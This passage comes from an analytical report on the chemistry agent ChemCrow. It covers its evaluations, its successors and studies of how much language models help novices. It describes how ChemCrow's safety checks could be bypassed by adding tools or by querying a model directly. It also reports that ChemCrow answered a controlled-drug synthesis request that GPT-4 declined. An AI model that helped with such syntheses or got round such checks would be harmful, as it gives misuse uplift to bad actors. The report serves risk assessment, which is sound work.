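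The condition about new tools is also hard to apply. Bran and colleagues designed ChemCrow to be easy to extend, and anyone can download the code, so someone with no connection to the original team could add a risky tool. In the article, the researchers give no test for when a new tool's risks are "notable" and don't specify who should decide.

White has since suggested that chemistry agents may not need such tools for much longer. In the late-2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, had come close to finishing some ambitious tasks in his pre-release testing but got stuck on a key step. He thought chemistry was "still not there", but expected the next release to manage synthesis planning. In his view, models already understood the principles of chemistry quite well and mostly failed at mechanical steps such as counting atoms and electrons. Once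 they could do those reliably, they would no longer need tools to handle molecules. A user could then send the same request directly to the model, bypassing ChemCrow's checks.

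## How much ChemCrow adds to a person's or a model's ability in chemistry

Bran and colleagues measured what ChemCrow adds to GPT-4 by giving both the same tasks and comparing their answers. Measuring what it adds to a person would require comparing people who use ChemCrow with people who use their usual tools, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### The authors' own evaluations

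For the first preprint, Bran and colleagues gave 12 tasks to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools, then scored the answers themselves from 1 to 10. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 for accuracy and 9.62 for completing the task, while GPT-4 averaged 4.79 and 6.87. Most of GPT-4's errors were in molecule names, SMILES strings or predicted reactions, which ChemCrow's tools look up or calculate. Because the graders had built ChemCrow, they recommended that an impartial team of chemists repeat the comparison.

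In one task, the user asked for a synthesis of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the price of the ingredients. GPT-4 outlined a long synthesis that does not produce the drug. ChemCrow's planner found a compound on sale that can be turned into atorvastatin in a single reaction. This is practical, but it leaves nearly all of the synthesis to the supplier, so ChemCrow did not have to plan the long synthesis that GPT-4 got wrong.

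In a longer version of the task, the user also asked whether making the drug was cheaper than buying it. ChemCrow compared $91 for the ingredients with $6 for the drug and recommended buying. It had looked up the prices and added them correctly, but it did not compare equal amounts. The $6 was for 1 mg of the drug, while the ingredients included 250 mg of the main compound, enough to make up to about 227 mg. Buying that much at the same price per milligram would cost over $1,300.

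The journal article has a better evaluation. Four expert chemists judged ChemCrow's and GPT-4's answers to 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. Bran and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers and had a language model summarize ChemCrow's, which hid its Thought and Action format, according to the supplement. They also turned the names and SMILES strings into drawings, which was difficult for some of GPT-4's answers because the names did not match the reactions it described. The chemists rated the chemistry, the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task, and chose the answer they preferred.

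The chemists preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 overall, especially on harder tasks. They rated the reasoning about equally, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both systems. The article's conclusion nevertheless lists reasoning among the areas where ChemCrow did better. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks, such as syntheses of paracetamol and DEET, which Bran and colleagues think it had memorized from its training data. DEET was also one of the four compounds that the robot made. Since GPT-4 could already write a good answer for DEET, ChemCrow's main contribution there was operating the robot.

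The evaluation is small, with four people judging the same 14 pairs of answers to give 56 ratings for each measure. The tasks were meant to test the use of chemistry tools, which favours ChemCrow, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks may be biased. GPT-4 had no internet access, so some of ChemCrow's lead may come from searching the web and the literature rather than from its chemistry software.

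The team seems to have graded only one answer per task from each system, so the grades don't show how much the answers vary between runs. In the repeat test, GPT-4 misread a correct product in two of five runs, so the grade for that task could depend on which run the chemists saw. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, because two failures in five are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

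### GPT-4 as a grader

Bran and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, grade the answers in the role of a teacher. It scored ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally in the first preprint and favoured plain GPT-4 in the journal version. The human graders preferred ChemCrow in both versions.

The task on Takemoto's catalyst shows how this happened. ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis that the chemists rated highly. GPT-4 proposed six steps, several of them unnecessary, and they do not lead to the catalyst. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade and wrote that GPT-4's answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". To see the mistake, a grader has to work out which molecule each step produces, and GPT-4 had just failed to do that when writing the answer. It could judge only whether the answer was fluent, organized and apparently complete. A simple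 preference for its own writing is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4 wrote ChemCrow's answers too.

EvaluatorGPT graded answers better when spotting a fault required little chemistry knowledge. On the atorvastatin task, it gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 6, because GPT-4 had left out the specific ingredients and prices the user wanted.

Refusals also lowered scores. One task in the first preprint was to explain how to make a controlled drug and describe the hazards of the substances involved. GPT-4 declined to give a synthesis, offered general safety advice and scored 5, while ChemCrow answered and scored 9. So a system can score higher on these tasks because it is more willing to help, even if it knows no more chemistry.

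### The same tools with stronger models

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested ChemCrow on far more questions and with two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also built their own agent, ChemToolAgent, whose 29 tools include improved versions of some of ChemCrow's. The tests included specialized tasks involving particular molecules and reactions, with 50 examples of each kind of task, and general questions resembling those in chemistry exams.

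| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow with GPT-4o | ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Working back from a product to its starting materials | 0.0 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
| Converting SMILES to a systematic name | 0.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Predicting a drug's side effects | 44.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| High-school and college chemistry questions | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
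| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

ChemCrow's tools helped most with predicting reactions, raising GPT-4o's score from 12% to 72% and Claude's from 22% to 70%. These similar final scores suggest that most of the improvement comes from IBM's reaction predictor and that the choice of language model matters little.

ChemCrow did poorly on tasks for which it had no suitable tool. It can turn a chemical's name into SMILES, but it has no dedicated tool for turning SMILES into a name or for predicting side effects. Its scores for identifying a product's starting materials probably understate its ability, because an answer counts only if it exactly matches the recorded ones, and chemists can often make the same product in several ways.

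ChemCrow did worse on the exam questions than the models it runs on did alone. With ChemCrow's tools, GPT-4o's score on the high-school and college questions fell from 80.5% to 43.3%, or about 26 fewer correct answers out of 70. Claude's score fell only from 76.7% to 68.6% with the same tools. The earlier SciGuard test showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale, as ChemCrow scored below plain GPT-4 on chemical hazards.

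A chemist and two doctoral students examined the mistakes ChemToolAgent made with GPT-4o to find out why tools can hurt performance. On the specialized tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools. The agent usually called the right tool correctly, but the tool's neural network made a wrong prediction. On the high-school and college questions, over 90% of the 64 errors were in the model's reasoning. Its overall approach was sound, but it used a wrong fact partway through, overlooked information, or chose the wrong option after a correct analysis.

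Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons why tools can lower a model's performance. The model has to choose tools, prepare their inputs and interpret their results while also solving the problem, which may make mistakes more likely. Tools can also return wrong or conflicting information that makes the model miss a question it could have answered correctly without them. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately. It also analysed ChemToolAgent's errors, not ChemCrow's, so it does not explain why ChemCrow's performance fell so much more with GPT-4o than with Claude.

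An agent could avoid much of this loss by answering directly when its tools don't help. Neither agent did this reliably, and ChemCrow's instruction to prefer tools to its own knowledge probably made it harder.

### Successors to ChemCrow

White and Cox both later worked at organizations that developed ChemCrow further. On 1 May 2025, FutureHouse, where White was head of science, launched a platform with three agents for searching the scientific literature and a fourth, Phoenix, for planning chemistry experiments. FutureHouse described Phoenix as "our deployment of ChemCrow" and labelled it experimental. A month later, FutureHouse released *ether0*, a reasoning model for chemistry with publicly available weights, and immediately added it to Phoenix.

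FutureHouse's agents are now part of a platform run by the company Edison Scientific, according to IntuitionLabs. The platform's chemistry agent is called Molecules. Ramos and Cox (2025) write in *Molecules* that the agent builds on ChemCrow and first appeared on their platform in May 2025, so it is apparently Phoenix under a new name. It has over 30 tools, including the open-source route planner AiZynthFinder, toxicity predictors, a drug database and a literature search agent.

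Ramos and Cox demonstrate Molecules on nearly the same question that ChemCrow got wrong in 2023, whether it is cheaper to make a compound or buy it. Their example is 10 g of caffeine. The agent finds a one-step route and looks for the yield, the share of the possible product that a reaction actually gives, but finds no definite figure and assumes 70%. It plans for enough ingredients to make 10/0.7, or about 14.3 g, in theory. It then works out how much of each ingredient this takes, rounds up to the package sizes on sale, and looks up the price of 10 g of finished caffeine. ChemCrow missed this step, though the user had reminded Molecules to take the quantities into account.

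On FutureHouse's benchmark for ether0, Molecules scored 60.2%, compared with 43.7% for ether0 alone. Some of the largest gains were in naming molecules and converting between ways of writing them. So in 2025, tools could still improve a model trained specifically for chemistry. But FutureHouse developed both systems as well as the benchmark, and the comparison does not show how much the tools would add to the strongest general models.

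White's prediction that models will stop needing their tools seems likely to hold for tools that make up for a weakness in the model, such as those that interpret SMILES strings. It is less likely to hold for tools that provide current information, since a model cannot work out today's price or a supplier's stock by reasoning. A model will also always need some connection to a robot to use one.

Some evidence from software engineering suggests that adding structure around a model matters less than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a basic setup with the best agents outside developers had built around them. The difference was largest in late 2024, at almost 40%, and has since shown signs of narrowing. The institute is unsure whether this trend will last, and chemistry may be different. The models in all of these comparisons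 date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

### Where a person could still get stuck

Making a compound takes information about it, a plan, materials, and enough practical skill. Better answers help most with the information and the plan.

A person no longer needs a specialized chemistry agent to get expert-level answers to chemistry questions. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on over 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which chemists with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 48%. On its questions about troubleshooting experiments, the experts scored 38% in chemistry. By late 2025, the best models outscored the experts on both kinds of question. The institute's most striking results were in biology, where models scored 60% above the experts on general questions and almost 90% above them on troubleshooting.

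These scores show that ChemCrow adds less to a non-expert's ability now than it did in 2023. The alternatives then were a web search or GPT-4 on its own, and today's are much better. One limit of the scores is that language models grade the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says that checking the quality of such graders remains a priority.

ChemCrow's tools improved the models most at planning, although the planning service was already available without ChemCrow. The predictions are also less reliable over several steps. If the tool predicts each reaction correctly 72% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all three reactions in a three-step plan right only about 37% of the time (0.72³).

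ChemCrow helps little with obtaining materials. It can look up whether a compound is for sale and at what price, but it has no tool for placing an order. Suppliers can still refuse a customer, and the law can restrict who may buy a substance. None of ChemCrow's evaluations tested whether users could obtain the materials its plans required.

The evidence on practical skill is limited too. IBM's robot, which few people can use, made the four harmless compounds, and people made the chromophore. None of the evaluations tested whether ChemCrow could guide an inexperienced person through a synthesis.

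The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is encouraging for teaching and worrying for misuse, but the institute does not say which of the tasks were in chemistry or how novices did without the model. The more frequent users may also have been more motivated, so their higher success rate may not be due to the model.

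Experts disagree about how much the need for practical skill holds people back. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can overcome this obstacle without today's language models, which didn't exist at the time. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or how many of them an AI system would have helped.

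### Trials with novices in biology

Researchers have done more controlled studies of uplift in biology than in chemistry. The biology results are useful for designing a chemistry trial, but they don't apply directly to ChemCrow, because working with cells and viruses takes different skills from organic synthesis.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The reported 4.16-fold improvement is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. All the work was done on a computer, so the study measures help with information and planning, not laboratory work.

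In another biological comparison of written plans, the UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with a language model as for people with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that included the practical work. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or the internet while attempting five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They registered the trial in advance and had outside experts review its risks.

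A chemistry trial could follow this design with a harmless target, such as a common medicine. Measuring what an agent like ChemCrow adds would require at least three groups: one with the internet and the separate chemistry programs, one that also has a current language model, and one that also has an agent connecting the model to those programs. The difference in results between the last two groups would be the agent's contribution. Researchers could score the plan and the finished product separately to see whether people with better plans also make the compound more often.
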